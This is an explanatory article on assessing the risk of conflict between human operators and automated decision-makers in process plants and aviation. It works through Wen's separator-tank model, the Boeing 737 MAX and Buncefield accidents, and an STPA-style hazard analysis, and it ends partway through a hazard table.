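# Assessing the risk of conflict between a human operator and an AI decision-maker

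## Two decision-makers on one process

In many aircraft, cars and industrial plants, a human operator and an automated system both monitor the same process and decide what to do about it. The automated system is sometimes a machine-learning model but often something much simpler. It takes its own measurements, draws a conclusion from them, and then acts or recommends an action. The operator and the system can disagree, and the disagreement can do harm even when the operator is competent and every component works as designed. They may push the process in opposite directions, or the operator may lose critical minutes working out what the automation is doing. Assessing the risk of conflict means finding where this can happen and estimating how likely and how harmful it would be.

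Aviation researchers were the first to study the subject. They use the term *automation surprise* for an operator's discovery that the automation is doing something unexpected, and Sarter, Woods and Billings wrote a handbook chapter on it in 1997. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes a case from July 2011. The French aerospace laboratory Onera was flying Ressac, an unmanned helicopter, on a plan that went to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. Rain began during the first leg, and the safety pilot took manual control to land. On the way he happened to fly over alpha, so the onboard software registered the first leg as complete. When the rain stopped, he handed control back. The team expected Ressac to continue towards alpha, but it headed for beta. Nobody present interpreted its behaviour correctly, and the operators took it for a failure and began to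 panic.

In 2022, He Wen, Faisal Khan and colleagues applied the idea to process safety, the discipline concerned with fires, spills and explosions in chemical and petroleum plants. They published a method for assessing conflict between operators and automated control systems. Two papers followed in 2023, on cyberattacks and on differences in situation awareness. *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, brings the work together. Wen found few in-depth studies of conflict in the process industries. Plants are less automated than aircraft or cars, so fewer conflicts arise there, but a single accident can be catastrophic.

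### Adviser, supervised actor, co-user of the controls

The phrase "second decision-maker" comes from a short overview by Wen (2023), *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, which argues that a control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that physically moves something, such as a valve motor) already has the basic units of AI because it can perceive, process logic and execute. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that assess a situation and plan for themselves, which excludes an ordinary level controller. They class a cruise missile as automatic because people made all its choices before launch. Wen's broader definition is probably more useful for assessing risk, because a simple controller working from a bad reading can counteract an operator's actions just as strongly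 as a sophisticated one. Findings about simple controllers may or may not carry over to systems that learn.

An AI can become a second decision-maker just by giving advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air-traffic arrangement in which the controller can accept a recommendation, override it, adjust its parameters, or check it with pilots, supervisors or ground staff. If the risk looks severe, the controller can also temporarily switch off particular AI functions and return to manual procedures. The AI has no direct control over the aircraft, so a disagreement affects the aircraft only through the controller's choice, though making that choice takes time and attention.

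Other systems, such as autopilots and driver-assistance systems, act by themselves for most of a journey while a person supervises. Pizziol and colleagues count the autopilot as an agent because it can change modes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot is doing. A supervisor with the authority to intervene may still do so late, because they must first notice that something has changed.

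In the tightest arrangement, the human and the AI can both move the same actuator. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes a modern airliner as a system in which the crew and the flight automation share the guidance of the aircraft, can each take it over from the other, and rely on different sensors, logic and knowledge. An autopilot that the pilot was supervising can therefore become a co-user of the controls as soon as the pilot grips the stick.

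What happens then depends on authority, meaning the right and the technical ability to make one's own action take effect when the other party disagrees. Tessier and Dehais grade it in three steps:

- With *access*, a party can use the resource once it is free.
- With *pre-emptability*, it can take the resource from the other party whenever it needs to.
- With a *control guarantee*, it can hold the resource and the other party cannot take it back.

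When two parties have only access, they must wait for each other, which leads to cooperation. They may keep taking control from each other indefinitely if both can pre-empt, behaviour that Tessier and Dehais call inefficient or even dangerous.

### Observation, interpretation and action

A car that can brake by itself can have all three kinds of conflict with its driver. If its radar reports an obstacle ahead while the driver sees an empty road, they have an *observation conflict*, in which they hold different values for the same quantity, here the distance to the nearest object. Now suppose the camera and the driver both register a van in the next lane edging towards the line. The software classes this as the start of a cut-in, while the driver thinks the van is only wobbling. This is an *interpretation conflict*, in which they draw different conclusions from the same data. If the car then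 brakes while the driver presses the accelerator, their actions are incompatible, which is an *action conflict*.

Unexpected braking of this sort is called phantom braking. Wen cites a survey by Moscoso Paredes and colleagues in which over 70 per cent of respondents had experienced it at least once.

One kind of conflict often leads to the next, and Wen distinguishes three paths. On the longest, the two parties observe different things, so they interpret the situation differently and then act differently. A shorter path starts when they interpret undisputed data differently. On the shortest, one party directly provokes an action conflict. On any path, the result affects the next set of observations, so a conflict can reinforce itself.

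Wen places the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on the longest path. A sensor supplied a false angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down, opposing the pilots' attempts to recover. The Ressac flight fits the shorter path better because the dispute was over which leg of the plan was current. Conflicts often start with a faulty sensor, but they can also start without one.

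### The separator tank

Wen's main worked example is a two-phase separator, a vessel in which crude oil settles at the bottom while gas leaves at the top. The tank is 1 m high with a cross-section of 1 m², and the oil should stand at 0.50 m. The operator reads the level from a sight gauge, a transparent tube in which the oil stands as high as it does in the tank. The controller uses a differential pressure transmitter, which calculates the level from the liquid's pressure. The operator and the controller can adjust the same valve at the same time, and opening it raises the level.

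The level varies slightly even when the process is working properly. Wen gives it a *standard deviation* (the typical distance of values from their average) of 0.01 m. Wen also assumes that readings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve, so about 68 per cent fall within one standard deviation of the set level, between 0.49 and 0.51 m, and about 99.7 per cent within three, between 0.47 and 0.53 m.

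For the simulation Wen treats the crude as water and the separator as an ordinary water tank, and starts from a simple balance:

C · dh/dt = b · u − a · √h

Here h is the oil level, u is the valve opening, C is the cross-section of the tank, and a and b are constants for the outflow and inflow. The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, and outflow increases with the level. The valve is half open at the set level.

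Wen then runs the simulation on the transfer function G(s) = 0.8 / (2s² + s), a compact formula for how an output responds to an input. With the valve left at 60 per cent, the level in the balance equation above would settle at 0.72 m because the outflow rises to match the inflow, but in the transfer function the level keeps climbing until the tank is full (own calculation). A lasting disagreement over the valve is therefore more dangerous in the simulation than in the balance equation. Wen's maximum inflow of 1 m³ per second would also fill the empty tank in about a second, so this is a teaching model rather than a design for a real vessel.

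No person takes part in the simulation. The automated side is a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which sets the valve based on the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The simulated operator is a simpler formula that responds only to the present error. In one episode, the two drive the valve in opposite directions until it breaks and the tank overflows. The example makes the quantities easy to follow but gives no evidence of how a real operator would behave.

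### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree on what should count as a conflict, and the definition used determines which events an assessment will pick up. As Wen reports it, Castelfranchi's (2000) definition in *Conflict Ontology* requires that the agents have at least two contradictory goals, are aware of the contradiction, and have to make a choice.

Pizziol (2013), in *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*, defines conflict by what the two parties do. In Wen's summary, a conflict is the execution of actions that are effective but logically, physically or epistemically incoherent. The earlier paper by Pizziol and colleagues describes actions as incoherent at the level of the whole system when one tends to take the system to one state and another tends to take it to a different state, though each may make sense to the party performing it.

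Their examples all involve two agents flying one aircraft. The incoherence is *logical* if the aircraft is at 4,000 feet and one agent wants 6,000 while the other wants 2,000. It is *physical* if one agent needs thrust to climb, the other needs thrust to turn, and there is too little for both. It is *epistemic*, a matter of knowledge, if both want 5,000 feet but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000, so the first will descend while the second climbs. Pizziol and colleagues add that incoherent actions amount to a conflict only where they or their consequences matter, for instance to safety or to the mission.

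Wen uses the broadest definition, in which a conflict is any difference in how the human operator and the AI observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. They can be in conflict even if their goals are compatible, neither is aware of the difference, and neither has acted yet.

| Case | Castelfranchi | Pizziol and colleagues | Wen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge and transmitter differ by 4 cm; neither party has acted | No | No | Yes, observation |
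| Both want 0.50 m; the controller closes the valve while the operator opens it | No, the goal is shared | Yes, epistemic | Yes, observation and action |
| The autopilot climbs while the pilot believes the aircraft is level | No, awareness is missing | Yes, epistemic | Yes, interpretation |
| Goals clash, both parties know it and one must yield; neither has acted | Yes | Not yet | Only once it shows in a conclusion or an action |
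| Gauge and transmitter differ by 2 mm | No | No | Yes by the wording |
| Both accept the same false reading | No | No | No |

The awareness condition is the hardest to defend for safety work. Pizziol and colleagues put ten general-aviation pilots in a flight simulator and arranged for the autopilot to start climbing just after air-traffic control had told them to level off. One pilot avoided the situation by slowing down. Eight of the other nine flew through the altitude limit while another aircraft was 600 feet above them, and all eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the autopilot's change of mode nor the excess height. A definition that required awareness would exclude those eight cases. Castelfranchi may not have meant the condition to be universal, since *The cognition of conflict* (2015) separates objective from subjective conflicts and raises the question of whether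 agents can be in conflict without being aware of it.

Wen's wording has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it makes conflict permanent, because two instruments never agree to the last millimetre. In practice, Wen applies a limit and counts an observation conflict in the separator only when the readings differ by more than one standard deviation. That limit is statistical and does not reflect whether a centimetre of oil matters. The condition that Pizziol and colleagues add fills this gap. Together, the two approaches give a workable definition: a conflict is a difference between human and AI in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do about it, large enough to matter for the task. This definition still excludes the *agreed error* in the last row of the table, where human and AI agree and both are wrong.

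### Probability, severity and risk

*Probability* is how likely an event is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). *Severity* is how bad the consequences would be, measured in money, injuries or some agreed score. *Risk* combines the two, and Wen follows the common practice of multiplying them. If a dispute over the valve had a 2 per cent chance of causing a $500,000 spill in a given year, the risk would be $10,000 a year (illustrative figures). A 20 per cent chance of a $50,000 spill gives the same figure, although a plant manager might reasonably treat the two very differently.

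Risk in this sense depends on how the AI is used, so the same system can carry very different risks in different places. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes risk in terms of the consequence of a wrong decision and the system's influence, meaning the weight given to its output relative to other evidence. A level estimate has little influence if an operator compares it with two other instruments, but a great deal if it controls the valve directly.

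Alongside severity and probability, that framework includes *detectability*, the chance of catching an error before it does harm. The separator's sight gauge is valuable because it makes errors easier to catch. If the plant replaced it with a screen showing the transmitter's value, the operator and the AI would always have the same reading, and a false one would be much harder to catch.

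## How conflict differs from fault, failure and human error

A *fault* is an abnormal condition in a component, such as a level transmitter that drifts. A *failure* is the loss of a required function, as when a valve no longer moves. A *human error* is an unintended slip or misjudgement. Wen distinguishes it from violations, where someone knowingly breaks a rule, and from sabotage. Safety engineers have had methods for analysing all three for decades. Wen argues that conflict between a human and an AI is different, that faults tend to mask it, and that it needs its own analysis.

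If conflict only ever occurred together with a fault, a good fault analysis would probably be enough. But each can occur without the other:

| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | The separator's gauge and transmitter both show 0.50 m, and nobody touches the valve | The unmanned helicopter Ressac heads for beta while its operators expect alpha |
| Fault | Buncefield fuel depot, 2005: a gauge sticks, and nobody has a different reading | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: a false angle of attack sets automation against crew |

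Nothing on Ressac was broken. The software had followed its own rules, and the pilot had a good reason to take over.

The separator can also produce a conflict without a fault. Its transmitter infers the oil level from pressure, so it needs a value for the oil's density. Suppose engineers calibrated it for crude of 900 kg per cubic metre and a lighter crude of 850 arrives. With the oil at 0.50 m, the transmitter gives 0.47 m and the sight gauge 0.50 m, although both instruments are working properly. The controller opens the valve and holds the true level at about 0.53 m, which the operator can see is too high (own calculation, illustrative densities).

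Suppose the operator hears by telephone that a large slug of liquid is coming, and lowers the level to 0.45 m to make room. The controller, still set to 0.50 m, acts to raise it again. Both have the same level reading, but they move the valve in opposite directions because the operator has information for which the controller has no input.

If the density setting or the missing input counted as a design fault, every bad outcome would involve a fault by definition, and maintenance crews could no longer use the term to identify what to repair.

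The cell with a fault and no conflict covers two different situations. If the operator and the control system both treat the transmitter as broken, they agree and there is probably little danger. The dangerous situation is an agreed error, which can arise because both parties depend on one instrument, share a mistaken assumption, or because the operator accepts the AI's value. An agreed error can also occur without a fault. If the operator's only source were a screen repeating the transmitter's value, the lighter crude would give both parties 0.47 m, and both would want the valve open.

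### The founding papers on fault and conflict

Wen's writing is inconsistent about whether a fault is the cause or the symptom of a conflict. The overview says that conflict needs to be distinguished from fault and failure. The thesis says that a conflict is "based on a fault", then that a fault is the symptom of the conflict, and then that conflict and failure both result from a fault.

The mathematics takes the first of these positions. Wen writes the AI's reading as the normal value plus any sensor fault (f_S) and any effect of a cyberattack (f_C). The human's reading is the same normal value plus any human error (f_H) and any sabotage (f_I). Subtracting one from the other removes the normal value:

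observation difference = f_S + f_C − f_H − f_I

If nothing is abnormal, all four terms are zero and there is no observation conflict. This holds only because the equation gives both parties the same normal value to start from, and the lighter crude breaks that assumption. Wen doesn't point out that equal errors cancel. If the transmitter and the operator's gauge both read 4 cm too high, the difference is zero, just as in normal operation. The conflict risk is then also zero, because Wen sets the probability of conflict to zero when the difference is zero.

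The thesis also requires "a confirmed fault" before an action conflict can occur, meaning that the AI's reading and the human's reading both lie more than three standard deviations from the set level. In the separator, both readings would have to be outside the range from 0.47 to 0.53 m. This excludes the case where the operator makes room for the slug while both readings are still normal.

It also excludes the start of the worst conflict in Wen's own simulation, which breaks the valve and floods the tank. Wen dates that action conflict from 2,060 seconds, when the transmitter reads 0.54 m and the two readings differ by 0.04 m. The operator's reading is therefore 0.50 m, the set level (own calculation from Wen's figures), so only the transmitter's reading is out of range.

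The condition makes some sense for the sequence Wen had in mind, in which an alarm sounds, the operator checks it, and the operator and the AI dispute the remedy only after both accept that something is wrong. Phantom braking doesn't follow that sequence because the driver sees nothing wrong, yet Wen counts it as a conflict without a failure. The later work on situation awareness is less strict and allows an interpretation conflict to start from a logic error or a misunderstanding even when the observations contain no errors. It seems best to drop the requirement of a confirmed fault, and the measured differences can be calculated without it.

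### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Wen presents these crashes as a typical sensor fault that led to conflict. The investigations let us distinguish the fault from the design assumption that made it dangerous, and both from the struggle that followed. The system involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could turn the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim.

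Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Bellamy (2019) gives the error as 21 degrees. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) traces the error to a Florida repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor.

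Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the reading from the right one. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian investigators blamed a defective sensor. On the NTSB's account, two different faults led to the same automatic response.

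A high reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS if the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with ordinary use of the controls and without exceptional skill, retrim immediately, and follow the procedures they had memorised.

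In a simulator test, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading itself, which would also have set off the vibrating control column that warns of a stall and the alerts that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews in both accidents had to deal with all of these effects at once.

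DW reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing's assumptions to be consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the same investigators as calling the assumptions inconsistent with the rating of "major".

Flight data from Lion Air 610 show that MCAS and the crew repeatedly trimmed the stabiliser in opposite directions. MCAS moved it nose-down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed nose-up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS started again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended, but nobody had briefed the crew on MCAS, as Bellamy notes, so they had no way of knowing this. Once the flaps were up again, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input, but the last few only partly.

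On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same 20-degree error and the same automatic inputs. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This crew ended the conflict with the software, while the next crew kept fighting it. Because the fault and the software were the same on both flights, that difference is probably the best evidence in either investigation that the conflict deserves attention separately from the fault.

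The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the nose down again.

The pilots could stop or reverse every MCAS input with their trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Wen's claim that MCAS prevented the pilot from pulling up manually is therefore too strong. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, each side could pre-empt the other, and the crew could keep control permanently only by using the cutout.

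Investigators still disagree about human error in the Ethiopian case. FlightGlobal reports that the US board disputes the suggestion that the aircraft was unrecoverable and holds that appropriate crew management could have saved it. The French investigators, the BEA (2023), accept the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but object to the analysis of the crew's performance, mainly in the period before MCAS activated. Calling the crew's response an error requires a standard for what a crew should have done, and these flights put the standard used for certification in doubt. The flight recorder shows repeated trimming in opposite directions whether or not the crew erred.

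### Buncefield, where nobody disagreed

Wen also describes the Buncefield fire as a conflict and says the operator encountered observation conflicts similar to those of the 737 MAX pilots. Accounts of the accident don't support this.

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. *Buncefield why did it happen* (Brazier, 2011), which draws on the official report, explains that staff followed the level on a gauge and that an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, so nothing could alert the control room. The British regulator's own report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, lists both the switch and the gauging system under the root causes of the loss of containment.

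Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that petrol flowed into the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour, and that the gauge reading did not change from about 3.00 am. The tank should have been full by 5.20 am. By then, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had entered since the reading stopped changing (own calculation).

An observation conflict requires two values, and the control room had only one. The switch should have supplied the second, but a failed switch gives no signal, and neither does a working switch when the tank is half full. The staff believed there was room in the tank and the instruments showed the same, but both were wrong. This is an agreed error, nearly the opposite of what happened on the 737 MAX.

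There was evidence that the gauge was wrong, but no one put it together. A level can't stay constant while a pipeline is filling the tank and nothing is leaving it. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 faults in the tank gauging in three months, which the staff had not communicated properly. Someone who remembered those faults and distrusted the flat reading would have created a welcome conflict with the gauge.

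The working conditions made that unlikely. An article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers describes a fourfold increase in workload, with no fixed breaks and 84-hour weeks common. Staff were watching three incoming pipelines and had no direct control over two of them. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to stop the flow in those two were to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site.

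### What the standard methods take for granted

Conventional safety analysis relies mainly on four methods. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures and conditions that could cause it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* starts from each possible failure of each component and traces its effects upwards. *Layers of protection analysis* estimates how often an accident will happen despite a series of safeguards. *Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. An analyst can extend any of these methods, but in ordinary use each leaves gaps.

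| Method | What the analyst usually takes for granted | What is likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The tree contains every relevant event, and causes that must coincide are independent | Conflict between sound parties; agreed error from a shared cause |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | One item fails while everything else, including the operator, works as specified | Conflict between sound parties; agreed error that takes two deviations |
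| Layers of protection analysis | Each safeguard works or fails independently, and a working one helps | Conflict in which a working safeguard opposes the operator; agreed error from a shared instrument |
| Human reliability analysis | The right action is known, and the question is whether the person takes it | Conflict in which the person acts correctly; agreed error in which everyone follows procedure |

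*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) describes how analysts estimate accident frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each independent protection layer fails when needed. If an initiating event occurs once in ten years, an operator fails to respond to an alarm one time in ten (Wen's typical value), and an automatic trip fails one time in a hundred, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years.

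If the alarm and the trip use the same transmitter, and the trip fails only when the transmitter does, the operator gets no alarm whenever the trip fails. The operator's factor of 0.1 then no longer applies, and the estimate rises to one accident in 1,000 years (own calculation, illustrative figures).

Conflict poses a more basic problem for layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The method multiplies probabilities, none of which can exceed one, so adding a layer can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. It therefore can't represent a second actor that makes matters worse while working properly. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that, after Buncefield, an industry task group suggested using LOPA to decide how dependable overfill protection should be. That was reasonable for switches that had failed, but it would not have helped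 much with a working controller that kept opening the valve.

Human reliability analysis comes closest to covering conflict. Wen describes IDHEAS-Data, a US nuclear data set with 20 factors that influence performance, including the interface, how transparent the instrumentation is to the staff, and whether information is available and reliable. *InSight-R* (2025) proposes to identify likely human failures in digital control rooms by linking operators' behaviour to the structure of the interface. An analyst can therefore record that confusing automation makes errors more likely. But the result is still a probability that the person fails, and the automation is treated as part of the surroundings. Wen complains that research on human error and research on AI failure run separately, so few studies estimate the two together.

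### Whether existing hazard methods are enough

A sceptic could accept all these gaps and still see no need for a new kind of analysis, because methods already exist for systems in which several controllers interact. Elliott's study of Buncefield uses one such method, a systems-theoretic accident analysis, to trace commands and information between the switch, the computer, the supervisor, the managers and head office. The analysis covers an agreed error without any theory of human-AI conflict.

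In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who all work at the Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor, make a related proposal to treat AI as part of the safety barriers that companies already manage. An AI might be a barrier itself, for instance by shutting down equipment. It might also monitor the condition of other barriers or help operators with safety-critical tasks, such as working out what is wrong during a flood of alarms. This approach lets companies build on their existing methods and base the assessment on a particular installation instead of a laboratory test.

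The sceptic is right about a good deal. The assessment of MCAS went wrong because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. An analyst who used Wen's method with the same assumption would presumably have found a short conflict and a low risk, because renaming the hazard does not correct a bad assumption about people.

Ringstad and colleagues list loss of oversight, over-reliance and low trust among the problems of interaction, but not the case where a fault-free AI and an operator who has made no error move the same valve in opposite directions. They also say that practical tools for their approach still need work. A map of who controls what can show where two parties might clash without showing how far apart they are at a given moment or whether the gap is growing, which Wen tries to measure. On balance, conflict looks like a set of questions to add to an existing hazard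 study, and the case for a separate discipline is weak. The most useful of those questions is what happens if everything works and the two parties still disagree.

### Disagreement as a safeguard

Disagreement can be dangerous, but it also helps people discover that something is wrong. In the first episode of Wen's simulation, the transmitter starts to drift at 500 seconds and sets off an alarm at 600. The operator sees a normal level in the sight gauge, suspects sand in the transmitter, and flushes it at 800 seconds. By 900 the reading is normal again. Wen records this as a resolved conflict, but the conflict also exposed a fault in the transmitter.

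Counting only conflicts can make a design look better even though it leaves more errors undetected. Suppose the transmitter and the gauge are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is wrong 1.98 per cent of the time, and the readings then conflict. Both are wrong 0.01 per cent of the time, and they agree on a wrong value at most that often, because they may be wrong in different ways. If the gauge is replaced with a screen that repeats the transmitter's value, the conflicts disappear, but the two readings agree on a wrong value 1 per cent of the time, at least a hundred times as often as before (own calculation, illustrative figures).

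The 737 MAX had two angle-ofattack sensors and could have checked one against the other. On the Lion Air aircraft, their readings differed by about 20 degrees on two consecutive flights, but MCAS did not use the difference. An alert should have told the crew about it, but AirlineRatings reports that the alert was not working, and investigators noted that without it the crew could not document the miscalibrated sensor. The captain of the earlier flight told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but he had no angle-of-attack alert to report.

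This kind of check works only if the second source is independent. Ringstad and colleagues apply the same requirement to technical barriers, which they say should withstand failures in other systems as far as practicable. They also warn that many proposals for managing AI risk rely too heavily on a person as the final barrier and assume that effective oversight is possible. An operator who has stopped looking at the sight gauge and reads only the controller's screen is no longer a second source, even if the organisation formally treats them as one.

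The time available to the operator also matters. In Wen's first episode, neither the operator nor the controller moved the valve, so the operator had 200 seconds after the alarm to find out which reading was wrong. On the 737 MAX, the automation was already acting on its reading, and each time the crew stopped trimming, they had only about five seconds before it could push the nose down again.

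## Finding where human and AI can clash

An analyst who adds questions about conflict to an existing hazard study needs to know what to ask and in what order. The best starting point is probably *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst using STPA looks for commands that would be dangerous in a given situation, whether or not any component has failed. Monkhouse (2022) adapts the method to a driver and an automated car that share the controls in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*.

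For a human and an AI working on the same process, the analysis can go in this order:

1. Draw who senses, who decides and who acts.
2. Record each party's data, goals, model of the process and authority.
3. Go through each decision with guide questions, for each party alone and then for both together.
4. Trace each clash to a loss, and note what could start it.
5. Record the safeguards, and check that they would still work during the clash.

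Before starting, the analyst decides which outcomes count as losses. For the separator, these could be an oil spill, a broken valve, and gas escaping through the oil outlet when the level falls too low.

### Drawing the two controllers

An STPA diagram shows each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it gets. By convention, the controller with the most authority goes at the top. Monkhouse argues that putting the driver above the automation would hide that they share control, so she uses a model of driving that can represent both.

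For the separator, the analyst needs to draw two loops. One runs from the sight gauge through the operator to the valve, and the other runs from the pressure transmitter through the controller to the same valve. Wen describes humans and AI as following the same procedure of observing, interpreting, deciding and executing, so the analyst can draw the same four boxes for each party and see where the lines join. Lines that join at the valve indicate a risk of an action conflict. If a screen replaced the sight gauge, the lines would also join at the transmitter, indicating a risk of an agreed error.

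The drawing should also show how the valve responds to two commands at once. It might follow the latest command, add the two together, or follow the command from whichever party has priority. The possible clashes differ in each case.

The record of what each party knows and wants fits in a small table. This one includes the operator who hears by telephone that a slug of liquid is coming:

| | Operator | Controller |
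|---|---|---|
| Data | Sight gauge, alarms, telephone calls | Pressure transmitter |
| Goal | 0.50 m, or less when a slug is coming | The set level, 0.50 m |
| Model of the process | Opening the valve raises the level; sand can foul the transmitter | A given pressure means a given level, at one assumed oil density |
| Authority | Can move the valve and flush or reset the transmitter | Can move the valve |

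Every row where the two columns differ is a possible source of conflict. The goals row is easy to leave incomplete because operators consider things that nobody has programmed. Texas A&M University (2024) describes a feature article in the *AIChE Journal* by Khan, Arunthavanathan and colleagues on intelligence augmentation (AI that supports human judgement) in process safety. The researchers contrast AI responses based on data analysis with the broader considerations that people bring, including ethical and social ones. These considerations belong in the table because they can give a competent operator a good reason to overrule a controller that is working properly.

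The authority row also needs care, because a clash can occur even when the operator has the final say on paper. Wen holds that an action conflict can occur only if the controller's priority equals or exceeds the operator's, since otherwise the operator can take over. But the crew of Lion Air 610 could have cut out the electric trim, and the conflict continued because they did not. Before ruling out a clash, an analyst should consider whether the operator would realise that it was time to take over, and how long doing so would take.

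### Guide questions for one party and for two

STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the separator they look like this:

- *Nobody gives a command that the situation requires.* The level climbs past 0.53 m and the valve stays open.
- *A party gives a command that is dangerous in the situation.* The controller closes the valve at a normal level because the transmitter reads too high.
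- *The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.* The operator returns the valve to automatic control before resetting a faulty transmitter.
- *The command lasts too long or stops too soon.* The controller keeps opening the valve after the level has recovered.

If two parties can each open or close the valve, there are 16 questions to ask. Asking about one party at a time isn't enough, because a command that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with the other party's action. Monkhouse deals with this by including the other party's action in the description of the situation. For example, the lane-centring function steers while the driver is steering round an obstacle. Three such combinations should each have their own question.

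**Could one party undo what the other is doing?** This happens in the conflict over the slug, and it gets worse with time because a PID controller responds partly to the accumulated error. If the operator holds the level 5 cm below the set value, the accumulated error is ten times larger after 200 seconds than after 20, and that part of the controller's response grows in proportion. When the operator stops intervening, the valve may open much further than the level requires.

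The operator and the controller can clash even when both have the right reading and choose the right action, if they both make the same correction. Suppose the valve has slipped to 45 per cent open. In Wen's balance equation, the level would then settle at about 0.41 m, and opening the valve by five percentage points would restore it to 0.50 m. If the operator and the controller each add five points, the valve ends up at 55 per cent and the level rises towards about 0.61 m, well above the normal range, unless someone corrects it again (own calculation).

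A clash can occur when neither the operator nor the controller acts because each leaves the job to the other. For example, a technician might switch the controller to manual for maintenance and forget to switch it back. The operator sees the level rising and waits for the controller to adjust the valve, but it won't do so in manual mode. An analyst who looks only at commands that are given will miss this case.

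### What can start a clash

Wen names four causes of conflict: sensor faults, human errors, cyberattacks and sabotage. The six sensor faults are a short circuit, which makes the reading zero; an open circuit, which sends it off the scale; a stuck value; a constant offset; a random error; and a drift over time. Ageing, contamination or a loss of power can cause them. Human errors may occur during start-up, shutdown or maintenance, or when someone enters the initial settings, because at other times the operator mostly supervises.

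Attackers can inject false data, change the set level, or delay or block signals. Some attacks target the AI model, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. A saboteur might damage equipment, alter its parameters or force it to stop.

The reading alone often won't show what caused it. A constant offset may come from a biased sensor, an intruder's false data, a technician's mistaken entry or a malicious change of settings. In Wen's table of causes, false data can imitate all six sensor faults. The analyst should write down several possible causes for each clash, because the remedy depends on the cause, and flushing a transmitter won't stop an intruder.

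Wen also simulated attacks on the separator. When an intruder raised the set level from 0.50 to 0.80 m, the controller quickly brought the oil to the new level. In another run, false readings between 0.2 and 0.9 m, most often around 0.7 m, hid the problem until the operator noticed that the real level was rather low.

All four causes in the catalogue involve something abnormal, so none of them covers the expected slug of liquid. Wen comes closer to this case when comparing human-machine conflict with quarrels between people. That comparison covers differing goals, distrust, misunderstanding and who has authority. These belong in the catalogue as a fifth group.

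Driving gives more examples for that group. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn of mismatches between how people really behave and how automated vehicles are built to expect them to behave. One example is truck drivers who treated a system that needed constant supervision as though it didn't, and whose attention lapsed. Another is someone who normally drives a car with many automatic features and then rents a simpler one. Out of habit, that driver may leave a task to the rental car that it wasn't built to do, so nobody does it, even if the car is working perfectly.

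### The hazard table for the separator

Applying the guide questions and the causes to the separator produces a table like the one below. Some rows come from Wen's simulations and the others from the illustrative cases above.

| Situation | What the two parties do | Finding | Possible loss | Safeguard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transmitter drifts high while the gauge shows a falling level | Controller closes the valve; operator opens it | Opposed actions | Valve breaks and tank overflows | Alarm when the readings differ; switch that cuts out the controller |
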